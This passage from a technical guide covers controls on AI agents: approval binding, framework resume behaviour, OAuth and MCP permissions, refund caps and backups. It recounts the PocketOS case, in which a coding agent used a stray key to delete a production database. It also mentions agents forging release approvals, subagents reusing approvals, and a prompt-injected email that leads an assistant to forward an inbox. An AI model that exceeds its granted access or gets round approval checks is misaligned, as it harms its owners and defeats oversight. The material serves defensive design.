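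### A second approver

The shop might want two people to approve its largest refunds. AWS lists approval by several reviewers, or confirmation through a separate channel, as options for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Cloudflare's sample code keeps a list of who has approved, rejects a second approval from the same user, and runs the action once it has enough approvals. But the sample accepts whatever user name the calling program gives it. A real system has to take the name from the login, or one person (or an agent) could supply both approvals.

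When a refund needs two approvals, both have to cover the same frozen copy of the request. If someone corrects the amount after the first approval, the first approver must review it again. The person who asked for the refund shouldn't count as one of the two approvers.

A second approver adds less than people expect when both are inattentive. If each catches 60% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. On the same assumption, two approvers with that rate would together catch about 25%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since a person who can see a colleague's "yes" has a reason to read less. To avoid this, the harness can hide the first answer until the second has come in.

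### How frameworks pause and resume

An approver may take days to answer, so agent frameworks need a way to pause a run and resume it later. They differ in what they save and what they rerun, and this determines whether the call that runs after the pause is the approved one.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, saves the whole run as text, including the pending call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide suggests storing that text in a database and loading it when the approver answers. The run continues from where it was interrupted, so the model doesn't have to write the call again. The guide describes no signature on the saved text, so anyone who can edit the database could edit the refund. The SDK also lets the approver allow a tool for the rest of the run, and this permission remains after the run is saved and loaded. A supervisor who uses it for the refund tool has approved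 every later refund in that run, whatever its size.

In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several services. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the program stops when it reaches a call that needs approval, and the system records the call and its arguments. After the approval, the system runs the same program again from the top, using the saved results of calls that have already run instead of repeating them. If a call's method or arguments differ from those in the first pass, the run ends with an error. A program that puts the current time into an argument would fail this check, so developers have to save such values as a separate step. An old approval can't restart a run that has finished or been rejected.

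LangChain, another framework, restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs twice. If that code emails the customer, the customer gets two emails. If it calculates the refund, the new amount may differ from the one the supervisor approved, and the developer needs the comparison in step 5 to catch the change. For agents built on Claude, Anthropic lets developers either keep the program waiting until the person responds or defer the call, shut down, and resume later from the saved session.

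Of these, Cloudflare's replay comes closest to the seven steps, because it compares every call on every resume. The AI SDK's signature does the same for one call at a time, but developers have to turn it on, and its makers still label it experimental.

### When the approved command does more than it names

Two studies from September 2026 examined cases in which the command that ran matched the approved one character for character, but the result still went beyond the approval.

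Wang tested Claude Code in six kinds of situation, with 19 or 20 runs for each test. In the best-known kind, the agent had approval for one exact command, which commits changes to a project, saving them in its permanent history. The project contained a hook, a small script that runs automatically before every commit. This one added every changed file to the commit, including scratch notes the user hadn't meant to save. Hooks like this are common, and nobody had told the agent to do anything harmful. The notes ended up in the commit in 9 of 20 runs.

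In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower command that named only the file it had been working on. Claude Code blocked the command because it didn't match the approved text. In another run, the agent never tried to commit. So every commit that went through included the notes, and the 45% mainly measures how often the agent used the approved wording.

Wang then replayed the recorded runs to see what the seven-field token would have blocked.

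| What went beyond the approval | Without the token | With the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approved commit included an unintended file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file the permission didn't name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A session used an earlier session's approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A different program ran under the approved command's name | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
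| The command's description didn't mention the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The agent tried a tool that had no approval | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stopped both kinds of reuse because the agent or session in the call no longer matched the code. It did almost nothing to prevent side effects, because a hook changes none of the seven fields. The one commit it blocked had a harmless extra command attached, so it failed the exact comparison.

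The results in the table have some limitations. Wang wrote the approvals into the settings beforehand as rules, instead of having someone click "Allow" during the runs, and decided what each rule should be taken to permit. Many users who click "don't ask again" want the permission to last into the next session and wouldn't call that a failure. The earlier session's ID was also made up, because Claude Code's saved rules don't contain one. The runs weren't fully separate, since each began with a summary of a previous session on the same computer.

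*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what the approved commands did, sorting effects into six broad kinds, such as writing files, starting programs and using the network. On their own, 40 of the records missed at least one kind of effect. That number fell to 17 after adding general knowledge about commands, for example that installing a package writes files. It fell to 13 after also adding the project's own configuration files, which a program can read before anyone approves anything. All 13 came from artificial test projects. In eleven runs on real public projects, the corresponding numbers were 10, 2 and 0.

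Zhang and colleagues prove that reading the record more carefully can't close the gap. Suppose two projects use the same install command, but one runs a harmless script and the other sends files to a stranger. A rule based only on the command must treat them alike. If it allows the command with probability *p*, its decision is correct for the harmless project with probability *p* and for the harmful one with probability 1 − *p*, and these can't both be 1. The rule needs more information, such as the contents of the script.

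They then tried to supply that information in advance. A program read each project's configuration files and predicted the effects, and the team finalized the predictions before running 18 new workflows. One failed during setup. Across the other 17, records that included the predictions left out 3 effects in total, while records based on the command alone left out 10.

The predictions took up more of the approvers' attention, because the team's policy required another approval whenever a prediction turned up something notable, which happened in 17 of the 18 cases. In 9 of the 17 workflows that ran, the policy required another approval even though the workflow did nothing that the plain command hadn't already implied. A harness could avoid most of these extra requests by including the predicted effects in the request that the approver will see anyway.

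### What remains unsolved

Hidden side effects are the largest gap. Zhang and colleagues' six kinds of side effect are too coarse for the commit in Wang's test. "Writes files" would have been a correct prediction, but the approver still wouldn't have known that the commit included the scratch notes. Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't have helped either, because the hook was there from the start. Wang proposes analysing a project's hooks and scripts before asking for approval, but neither study has tested that on a commit like this one.

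A designer can avoid many mismatches between an approved action and its effects by giving the agent narrow operations instead of general commands. A refund call to a payment processor has a fixed, documented effect, while a shell command can trigger any code in the project. Where a general command is unavoidable, the harness can first run it on a copy of the project and show the approver the result, such as the list of files a commit would contain. Zhang and colleagues also propose confining the command to the effects in the approved record, so that an install approved without network access can't use the network, but they haven't built that part.

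It is also unclear how well tokens work when reuse is legitimate. Wang ran six live sessions with the token switched on. It blocked the reused approval every time, but none of the sessions finished its task. The task instructions and the agent's choices partly explain this. Still, a company that routinely hands work to subagents would need a way to pass on a permission deliberately, and Wang hasn't tested one.

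Nobody has measured how often such mismatches happen in ordinary use, because both teams built or selected projects in which they could occur. Wang tried to repeat the tests on OpenAI's Codex, but the version that runs from scripts seemed to have no approval step for individual calls, so there was nothing to compare.

Binding also does not prevent bad decisions. If the supervisor approves a refund for the wrong lamp, the token ensures that exactly that refund goes through. Salfeld-Nebgen notes that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that each pass every check, and recommends that a person also review unusual patterns across many actions.

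## Enforcing permissions in the connected service

An approval step applies only to requests that pass through it. An agent that finds a working key can bypass the harness and send a request straight to the connected service, leaving only the service's own checks to limit it.

This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. PocketOS kept its database on Railway, a cloud host. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the loss to Friday, 24 April.

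The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login failed because of mismatched credentials. It searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. The backups were gone too because, Crane wrote, Railway kept them in the same volume. His newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

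Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. The key was an account token, the broadest kind Railway issues. Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but it concedes that its screens didn't make the choice obvious. It also says the backups only looked unavailable, and that it keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data came back "apparently in full".

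Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway key by operation, environment or resource. Railway did have narrower keys limited by project and environment, but it describes none limited by operation. A project key for managing the production site's domains might therefore also have been able to delete the site's volume.

Railway changed its programming interface so that deletions wait 48 hours there as well, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each key can access. It announced the first change in *Changelog #0288*, writing that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, wouldn't prevent that, because an agent can type the name too. Confirmation by text message to the owner's phone would, but it would also break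 the unattended scripts that use the same interface. An undo window lets those scripts keep working.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's own tool server, which has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a tool server can't restrict an agent that doesn't use it. The agent in this case bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a key from a file.

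### Nine measures

The service, or a program in front of it that the agent can't bypass, can apply the following measures. Sam, a support worker at the lamp shop, is allowed to refund up to £100.

| Measure | At the lamp shop | At PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the user and the agent separately | The log shows "Sam, through the refund agent" | The request looked like one from an ordinary script |
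| Use the user's permissions, not a shared administrator's | Sam's £100 limit also applies to the agent | Little help, since the founder could presumably delete the volume himself |
| Narrow the credential by operation, resource, amount and time | Refunds only, this shop only, up to £100, for an hour | A key for domains alone could not have deleted a volume |
| Check every request in the service | The same rules apply to the website and the programming interface | The dashboard had a safeguard that the programming interface lacked |
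| Refuse by default | A new "cancel order" operation stays closed until the owner opens it | The key covered deletion although nobody had chosen that |
| Cap amounts, counts and rates | At most £500 of refunds in any 24 hours | No help, because one request did all the damage |
| Add an undo window | The shop can stop a refund during its hold | Two days to restore the volume |
| Keep backups out of the credential's reach | The agent's key can't delete order archives | The founder would have had a recent copy |
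| Return refusals that tell the agent to stop | "Refused. Report this to a supervisor." | A failed login sent the agent looking for another key |

OWASP calls the problem these measures address "excessive agency" and lists three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email through a plugin that can also send mail. A hostile email could make the assistant search the inbox and forward what it finds. The developer can choose a plugin that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only permission, or require the user to press "Send". Only the read-only login still prevents forwarding if the plugin has a bug or the agent finds another route to the mailbox, because the mail service itself blocks sending.

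OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth on its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. It is third on the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents. It includes identity and privilege abuse, in which leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope. The PocketOS case fits that description, although the key had leaked only into a file on the company's own machine.

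### Whose permissions the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it one shared account that can see everything. Suppose the lamp shop adds a chat agent to its website, and the agent looks up orders through an administrator account. Ana logs in and asks when her lamp will arrive, but instead of 10438 she types 10483, which is Ben's order. The order service confirms that the administrator account may read that order and returns Ben's name, address and purchases, which the agent passes on to Ana.

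A dishonest customer could exploit this deliberately by trying one order number after another. If the agent can also change delivery addresses, that customer could redirect Ben's parcel. The order service can't prevent this, because every customer's requests arrive under the same name. The developer could add an ownership check to each tool, but would have to remember to do so for every new tool.

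The order service should instead take Ana's identity from her login and look for an order with that number that belongs to her. It finds none and answers "not found", which also avoids confirming that the order exists. The model must not supply the customer's identity as an argument, since it could then supply Ben's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its *Security Best Practices* has a similar rule for shopping carts and other stored data. A server should file each cart under a user ID taken from the verified login, and reject the cart's number when anybody else presents it. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise recommends giving the model the user's own permissions rather than an administrator account, so that it can't do anything the user couldn't.

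The user's permissions can still be too broad. An agent with exactly the founder's permissions could have deleted the PocketOS volume, because founders can usually delete things. The service should therefore allow only what the user and the agent may both do:

*allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions*

If Sam may issue refunds up to £100 and edit customer records, and the agent may only issue refunds, then the agent working for Sam may issue refunds up to £100 and nothing else.

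The service can apply this rule only if it receives both identities. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to provide them. The harness sends Sam's token and the agent's token to an authorization server, the system that issues credentials, and asks for a new token for one service. With the login details left out, the request looks like this:

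```
POST /token

grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
audience           = order-service
scope              = refunds.write
subject_token      = (Sam's token)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (the refund agent's token)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The new token can name Sam as the subject and use a field called "act" to name the agent as the party acting for Sam. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. With impersonation, the alternative, the token identifies only Sam, so the service can't detect that an agent was involved, apply the agent's limits or log its part.

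The standard's main example issues a token that lasts 60 seconds. A short lifetime matters because the exchange doesn't firmly link the new token to the old one. If the shop cancels Sam's login at noon, the agent's token may keep working until it expires. When one agent hands work to another, the token can list the whole chain, but the earlier agents are listed only as a record, and the service may base its decision only on the user and the current agent.

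The standard leaves many decisions to each company, including whether an agent may act for a given user. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), an April draft from the body that sets internet standards, proposes a common format for the "act" field with a label for the type of party. It also leaves each company to decide whether an agent may act for a given user.

Some jobs, such as reconciling payments overnight, have no user. The agent acts under its own account, so only the limits on its credential restrict what it can do.

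### How narrow a credential can be

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. The app asks for named permissions called scopes, the user agrees, and the authorization server issues a token that carries them. The lamp shop's agent might send this request (simplified):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=lamp-shop-agent
    &scope=orders.read%20refunds.write
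```

The second scope allows refunds of both £48 and £4,800, on any order. A service can define finer scopes, but it would need a separate one for every amount and order. Railway's current scopes are coarse. Railway (2026) launched OAuth in January, three months before the PocketOS deletion, and users can choose which workspaces or projects to share. But Railway's *Scopes and User Consent* explains that workspace and project scopes correspond to whole roles, so an app can do whatever a person in that role could do.

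Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), address this problem. They describe scopes as adequate for a request such as read access to a profile, but not for a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. Their standard adds a field in which the app describes the permission it wants in detail. The shop's agent could ask for permission to make one refund:

```
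authorization_details = [{
  "type":    "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order":   "11207",
  "amount":  {"currency": "GBP", "value": "300.00"}
}]
```

The authorization server shows these details to the person who has to consent and includes them in the token it issues. The order service then checks each refund call against the token. Each service defines its own types, such as "refund" here. The authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise.

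A permission object grants every combination of the actions and data types it lists, so one that lists reading and writing for contacts and photos grants all four combinations. To let an agent read contacts and write photos but not write contacts, the developer has to send two objects. The objects also don't limit how often the agent can use a permission. The token in the standard's example lasts an hour, so the service has to count uses, or the agent could make two refunds with the same £300 permission.

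A permission this narrow is almost equivalent to an approval. When the supervisor approves the chandelier refund, the authorization server can issue a token in the supervisor's name for £300 on order 11207, and the payment service can check it without trusting the harness. The keyed code from the previous section serves the same purpose inside the shop's own systems.

The standard is harder to use than scopes, and it doesn't define how an app can find out which fields a service expects or how a service can explain that a token's details are insufficient. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes ways to do both. In the February version, a service's refusal can include a description of the missing permission that the app can copy into its next request. The proposal was still a draft in June, so for now a developer has to read each service's documentation and write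 the fields by hand.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach services through MCP servers, programs that offer a set of tools in a standard format. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth-based rules. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from the machine's settings. A coding agent on the same machine may be able to read those settings, as the PocketOS agent read a file.

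For web servers, the central rule is that a token works only on the server it was issued for. The agent's software must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for anything else. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service needs a separate token for it and must not forward the one it received. If the lamp shop's MCP server forwarded Sam's token to the payment processor, the processor's log would show the wrong caller, and anyone who stole the token could use it directly with the processor, bypassing the MCP server's limits.

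A session with an MCP server should start with few permissions and add more as needed. Suppose the agent has only the permission to read orders and calls the refund tool (again simplified):

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (token with orders.read)

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "11207", "amount": "300.00"}}}
```

The server should refuse with a code that means "forbidden" and name the missing permission:

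```
403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="refunds.write"
```

The agent's software should then ask the authorization server for a token with broader permissions, which normally brings the user back to a consent screen. The software may retry the call only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

Two parts of this design work against least privilege. First, if the server's initial refusal names no permissions, the software asks for every permission the server lists. The protocol's guidance gives two reasons for this: general-purpose software can't judge which permissions it needs, and the user can still decide on the consent screen. The guidance also warns server developers not to list everything, and if they ignore this, agents end up with all the server's permissions. Second, permissions accumulate because each new token should include the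 old permissions along with the new one. An agent that reads orders, then issues a refund, then changes a price ends up with all three permissions. The shop can limit this by starting a new session for each task.

The July version made few changes to the rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and describes them all as clarifications of established OAuth practice. One addition matters to larger companies. According to Descope, a vendor of login software, an official extension now lets a company's central login system decide which agent programs may reach which servers for which employees. Employees then see no consent screens, which saves them some routine approvals but makes the administrator's settings the only check at that point.

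### Refusals that end the attempt

The protocol's refusal prompts a request for the missing permission, which is right when a person can sensibly grant it. When the agent has hit a limit that nobody should lift on the spot, the service should respond differently. At the lamp shop, the service could reply: "Refused. This credential cannot refund more than £100. Retrying or using another key will not help. Stop and report this to a supervisor."

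The wording of a refusal message matters because an agent often treats an error as an obstacle to get around. The PocketOS agent, for example, hit a credential error and looked for a different credential. But the model may not follow a refusal message, just as it may not follow any other instruction, so the harness should count refusals and end the run after two or three on the same target. The owner should also search configuration files, old scripts and notes for forgotten keys, and make sure the agent can't reach any other key that still works. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted anything on Railway without the second key it found.

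### Rules outside the agent

A token can carry a limit on the size of one refund, but it can't keep a running total. Some rules also depend on facts that change after the authorization server issues the token, such as whether the order already has a refund. A policy engine, a separate program such as the open-source Open Policy Agent, handles these cases. Before each sensitive action, the service sends the policy engine the facts about the request, and the engine returns yes or no according to rules the owner has written. The service carries out the action only if the result is yes.

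AuthZEN is a standard format for these questions. Brossard has drafted a way to use the same structure in Rich Authorization Requests, so that a permission and a later check would describe an action in the same terms. A question about the chandelier refund might look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "user",  "id": "sam"},
  "action":   {"name": "refund"},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "11207"},
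  "context":  {"agent": "refund-agent",
               "amount_gbp": 300,
               "refunded_last_24h_gbp": 420}
}
```

The owner's rule might allow a refund when the agent is the refund agent, the amount is within the user's limit, and the total for the past 24 hours stays at or below £500. This request fails two of those conditions, since Sam's limit is £100 and the total would reach £720. The engine should refuse anything that no rule allows, and the service should refuse the request if the engine doesn't respond. Otherwise an agent (or an attacker) could get a forbidden refund by waiting for the engine to crash.

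When the service checks whether an action is allowed, it must take the facts from the login and its own records. If the agent reported the day's refund total, it could leave a refund out. The rules, like the harness's settings, must be stored where the agent can't edit them.

A £500 daily cap on refunds that resets at midnight lets an agent issue £500 at 23:55 and another £500 at 00:05, so a rolling 24-hour cap is safer. As with single-use approvals, the service has to check and update the total in one step, or two simultaneous refunds could both pass the check and together exceed the cap. A cap should also count effects, not just calls, because one bulk request can delete 41,000 customer records, and a limit of ten deletion calls an hour would count it as one.

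OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but don't prevent it. They slow the damage so that people have time to notice it. If the shop's cap is £500 in any 24 hours and somebody checks the refund list every morning, a runaway agent costs the shop roughly £500 before anyone notices. Without a cap, it can cost as much as the payment account holds. Rate limits protect data less well, because even if an agent can read only ten customers' files an hour, the shop can't get any of them back.

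### Undo windows and backups

An undo window only helps if somebody notices the deletion before the window closes. Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a business that is shut at weekends would not have found out until Monday, after a 48-hour window had closed. The owner should choose a window longer than the longest time the business goes unattended. The service should also notify a person when the window opens, through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent that tidies the owner's inbox could archive the notice.

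The window has to apply to every way of performing the action. Railway had the safeguard for people using its dashboard, but not for scripts and agents sending requests through its programming interface. The agent's credential also must not let it empty the recycle bin or shorten the window, because the agent could then delete something permanently with two requests instead of one.

No service can take back a sent email or a published password, so preventing harm from actions like these has to rely more on narrow credentials and human approval.

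Backups protect against a missed undo window if the credential that deletes the data can't delete them. Crane complained that a copy in the same volume doesn't protect against losing that volume. He is right whichever account of the backups is correct, because even if they survived, their owner could not see or restore them for two days. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the rest. A company can avoid this by copying its data each night to a different provider, using a key that can add new copies but can't delete old ones, and by occasionally practising a restore.

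Computing also reports that many people blamed PocketOS for letting an agent near live data. The criticism is partly fair, because the company had left a key in a readable file and had no recent backup elsewhere. But its founder says he didn't know what the key could do, and Railway agrees that its screens didn't make this clear. PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping the key out of the agent's reach, and Railway could have prevented it by delaying the deletion.

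### What permissions cannot tell

A service can't distinguish wanted from unwanted actions when the credential allows both, as the refund for the intact lamp showed. For example, an agent that deletes old test volumes needs a key that can delete test volumes, and with that key the host will also delete a test volume that should have been kept.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on MCP, explains that OAuth records a person's consent once, when they grant access, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways they never expected. If a customer connects a shopping agent in March to reorder light bulbs and it orders forty lamps in June, the shop's server treats the March consent as covering the lamps. Short-lived tokens require people to renew their consent, but this adds little protection if they click through the renewal screen without reading it.

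Allowed actions can also combine into a forbidden result, as in the earlier case of the raw invoice rows and the auditor. The file store and the mail server each have information only about their own part of the sequence. A policy engine could catch this only if it received the file's history as well as the request.

Narrower permissions let fewer unwanted actions through. If a token allows only one £300 refund on order 11207, the agent can get almost nothing wrong after the approval. The shop can also ask for approval less often when the limits already keep an action's worst result small.

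### The cost of narrow permissions

Narrow credentials take work because somebody has to list the operations each job uses, create a key for each agent, and replace the keys when they expire. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS key had more access than the work required because that was the easiest kind to create. This easily overlooked work leads people to choose the broad key unless the service makes the narrow one just as easy to create.

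Setting up a narrow key usually costs little compared with the loss it prevents. If it takes two hours, it costs £30 at the £15 an hour used earlier. It pays for itself if it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £30,000 loss. The chance and the loss could both be larger for a small company whose whole business sits in one database. A narrow key may not be worth setting up for an agent that only reads a public catalogue.

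Over time, blocked tasks cause more trouble than setup. An overnight job that lacks one permission stops at 2 a.m., and the tired engineer who fixes it may grant every permission to prevent another failure. An agent that lacks a permission may also look for a way around the restriction, as the agents in the persistence study did when they forged release approvals. MCP's guidance recommends that a server request the permission the current operation needs along with others commonly used with it, because asking for one at a time repeatedly interrupts the user. This makes the agent's permissions somewhat broader, but it avoids the fatigue that makes people careless about approvals. The owner can log which permissions the agent uses and remove the rest after a few weeks.

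Restricting employees' access doesn't always restrict access tokens. Railway's *Changelog #0303* (August 2026) introduced a trial feature for large customers that limits which projects each group of employees can reach. Railway's *Access Groups* page warns that turning it on doesn't change what a workspace token can reach. If an administrator restricts employees but not tokens, every agent that uses a workspace token keeps its old access.

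If a service offers only a key that can do everything, the shop can keep that key in the small checking program described earlier, which should accept only a short list of operations, with caps. The program has to check who the user is, or it becomes in effect a shared administrator account. A cruder method, which needs no programming, is to open a second account that contains only what the shop is willing to let the agent damage, and give the agent the key to that account. The second account could be a payment account with £500 in it, a separate mailbox, or a cloud account with only test data.

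## A refund agent worked through with numbers

Suppose the lamp shop grows into a large online retailer, and its agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month. The harness runs 9,200 of them, all for £50 or less, without asking anyone, and holds the other 800 for a supervisor. The retailer is fictional, but the approval rates and decision times come from Hossain and colleagues' comparison of four interfaces.

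### The payment service's rules

The agent's credential lets it read orders and create refunds. The payment service pays a refund only if all six of these conditions hold.

1. The credential covers the operation.
2. The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.
3. All refunds on the order, including this one, add up to no more than the customer paid.
4. This refund is £200 or less.
5. All refunds under this credential in the past 24 hours, including this one, add up to £2,000 or less.
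6. The request has a reference number that the service has not paid before.

Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes conditions 2 and 3 as fixed features of its service. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* points out that a service rejects a repeated full refund because the total would exceed the charge, but pays a repeated partial refund. Condition 6 covers this gap. Without it, if the agent refunds one £45 lamp from a £180 order and a network error makes the harness resend the request, the customer gets £90, and condition 3 still holds.

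If the small refunds average £20 and the large ones £100, the shop pays out about £264,000 a month, or £8,800 a day, which is far more than one credential allows. To meet condition 5, the shop therefore runs eight copies of the agent, one for each product line, each with its own credential. Each copy refunds about £1,100 on an average day. Stripe likewise recommends a separate restricted key for each use. No copy should be able to reach another's credential, or a single copy could refund up to £16,000 a day. Staff issue refunds above £200 themselves on the payment company's website.

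A real shop could get much of this from its payment company. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules an account holder can set to hold or block a refund based on its amount, whether an agent's key requested it, and how many requests have recently arrived. People cannot review their own requests. Keys tagged as belonging to an agent have a default approval rule for refunds. If that rule held all 10,000 refunds, reviewing them at 33.2 seconds each would take 92 hours a month, so the shop would limit the rule to refunds above £50.

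Two of the six conditions would probably still need the shop's own checking program. Stripe's rate condition counts requests, not pounds, so it can't enforce the £2,000 cap. Stripe also lets only one active rule apply to an action, which seems to rule out both holding refunds above £50 and blocking those above £200. Unanswered approval requests expire after 14 days, but British shops generally have 14 days to repay a customer once a cancelled order comes back, so they would want a shorter deadline.

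### One approval request

Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* includes a demonstration of a refund agent with a minimal approval step. Portia AI, a company that makes tools for building agents, wrote the agent, which reads an email about a faulty hoverboard and compares it with a written refund policy. Before the refund, the agent pauses so a person can review its reasoning and type "y". It then refunds the customer's most recent payment, which could be the wrong one if the customer has two orders.

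A customer has written in to ask for a refund, and the support worker, Sam, has passed the request to the agent.

```
REFUND £95.00 (live account, real money)

The agent requests approval to refund Mei Lindqvist the full £95.00 paid for an Arden floor lamp (order 20871), delivered on 3 November. The money would go back to the card used for the order, a Visa ending 4417, and none of it has been refunded yet. Sam told the agent to "Refund Mrs Lindqvist once the lamp is back," but the warehouse has no record that the lamp has arrived, and courier tracking has not been checked. Since receiving the task, the agent has read the order, the returns log and one email from the customer, which counts as outside text. It is using Sam's permissions through the floor-lamp agent's key, which has used £640 of its £2,000 in the past 24 hours. The refund can't be reliably undone, though some card refunds can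 be cancelled for a short time on the payment company's website. If the approver refuses, no money moves and Sam gets a message. The request lapses at 17:00 the next day if nobody answers.

Agent's comment: "The customer writes that she posted the lamp on Monday."

[Refund £95]   [Don't refund]   [Ask a question]
```

The harness uses its own records and the shop's to fill in every line except the comment. The comment is accurate, since the customer did write that. A supervisor who read only the comment and the amount would probably approve the refund, but the "Effect" line gives the reason not to.

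### Six cases

The table follows six proposals through the system. The checking program is the one that compares each outgoing call with the approved copy.

| Case | Layer that decides | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct £60 refund for a broken lamp | None stops it | The harness holds it, the supervisor approves it, the call matches the approved copy and all six conditions hold. |
| The agent proposes £480 for a £48 order | Payment service | Conditions 3 and 4 fail, even if the supervisor misses the extra zero. |
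| A customer's email asks for £75 to go to a different card | Payment service | Condition 2 fails. |
| Compaction drops the instruction to ask first, and the agent calls the refund tool for £120 | Harness | The harness holds the call because the £50 threshold is in its code. |
| The supervisor approves £60 on a £180 order, and the call that goes out is for £160 | Checking program | The call doesn't match the approved copy. All six conditions would have allowed it. |
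| The agent proposes £95 for a lamp that the customer never returned | Supervisor | All six conditions hold, so the refund goes through unless the supervisor refuses it. |

Researchers have tested cases similar to the different-card case in simulated shops. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and have the money sent to a Mastercard. The agent offers to do so, but a program that checks the agent's calls against the shop's policy stops the refund. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the simulated customer is instructed to call a refusal unacceptable and threaten to complain. A similar check rejects a refund to the customer's PayPal account, and the agent passes the case to a member of staff. The check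 compares two payment methods, so the customer's pressure can't change its result, though it may sway a model.

Honest customers lose little from the rule. Stripe explains that when a card has expired or the customer has cancelled it, the card issuer usually credits the refund to the replacement card.

In the lost-instruction case, the service would have paid the £120 because the amount is under every limit. If the shop had relied on the instruction alone and one copy of the agent had started issuing wrong refunds on a Friday evening, that copy could have paid out £2,000 three times by Monday morning, a total of £6,000. An approval rule at Stripe would stop both this case and the changed amount. Stripe holds the agent's original request and completes it after approval, so the agent doesn't have to send a second one.

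The unreturned lamp is the hardest case because nothing in the payment records is wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, uses a simulated refund tool with the same gap. The tool rejects unknown orders, repeat refunds and amounts above the order total. The agent can look up whether a customer is eligible for a refund, but the tool doesn't check this before paying.

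### How many wrong refunds get through

Suppose 20 of the 800 refunds that go to a supervisor are wrong, and 12 of those break one of the service's conditions. The other eight resemble the unreturned lamp. The service's conditions therefore reduce the number of wrong refunds that depend on the supervisor from 20 to eight. The number of wrong refunds the shop pays is the number that depend on the supervisor multiplied by the unsafe approval rate, which Hossain and colleagues measured at 55.0% with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the full, organised request.

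| Wrong refunds paid each month | Conventional prompt | Full request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the service's conditions | 20 × 55.0% = 11.0 | 20 × 24.2% = 4.8 |
| With the service's conditions | 8 × 55.0% = 4.4 | 8 × 24.2% = 1.9 |

The conditions alone prevent 60% of the losses, the better request alone prevents 56%, and both together prevent 82%.

This assumes that supervisors are equally likely to miss every kind of wrong refund, but a £480 refund on a £48 order is easier to spot than a missing return. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, using the full request, approved 7 of 40 unsafe actions whose problem was visible in the call, and 22 of 80 whose problem was in earlier steps. At those rates, 4.3 wrong refunds would get through each month without the service's conditions, and 2.2 with them. The conditions still halve the losses, though they matter a little less than the table suggests.

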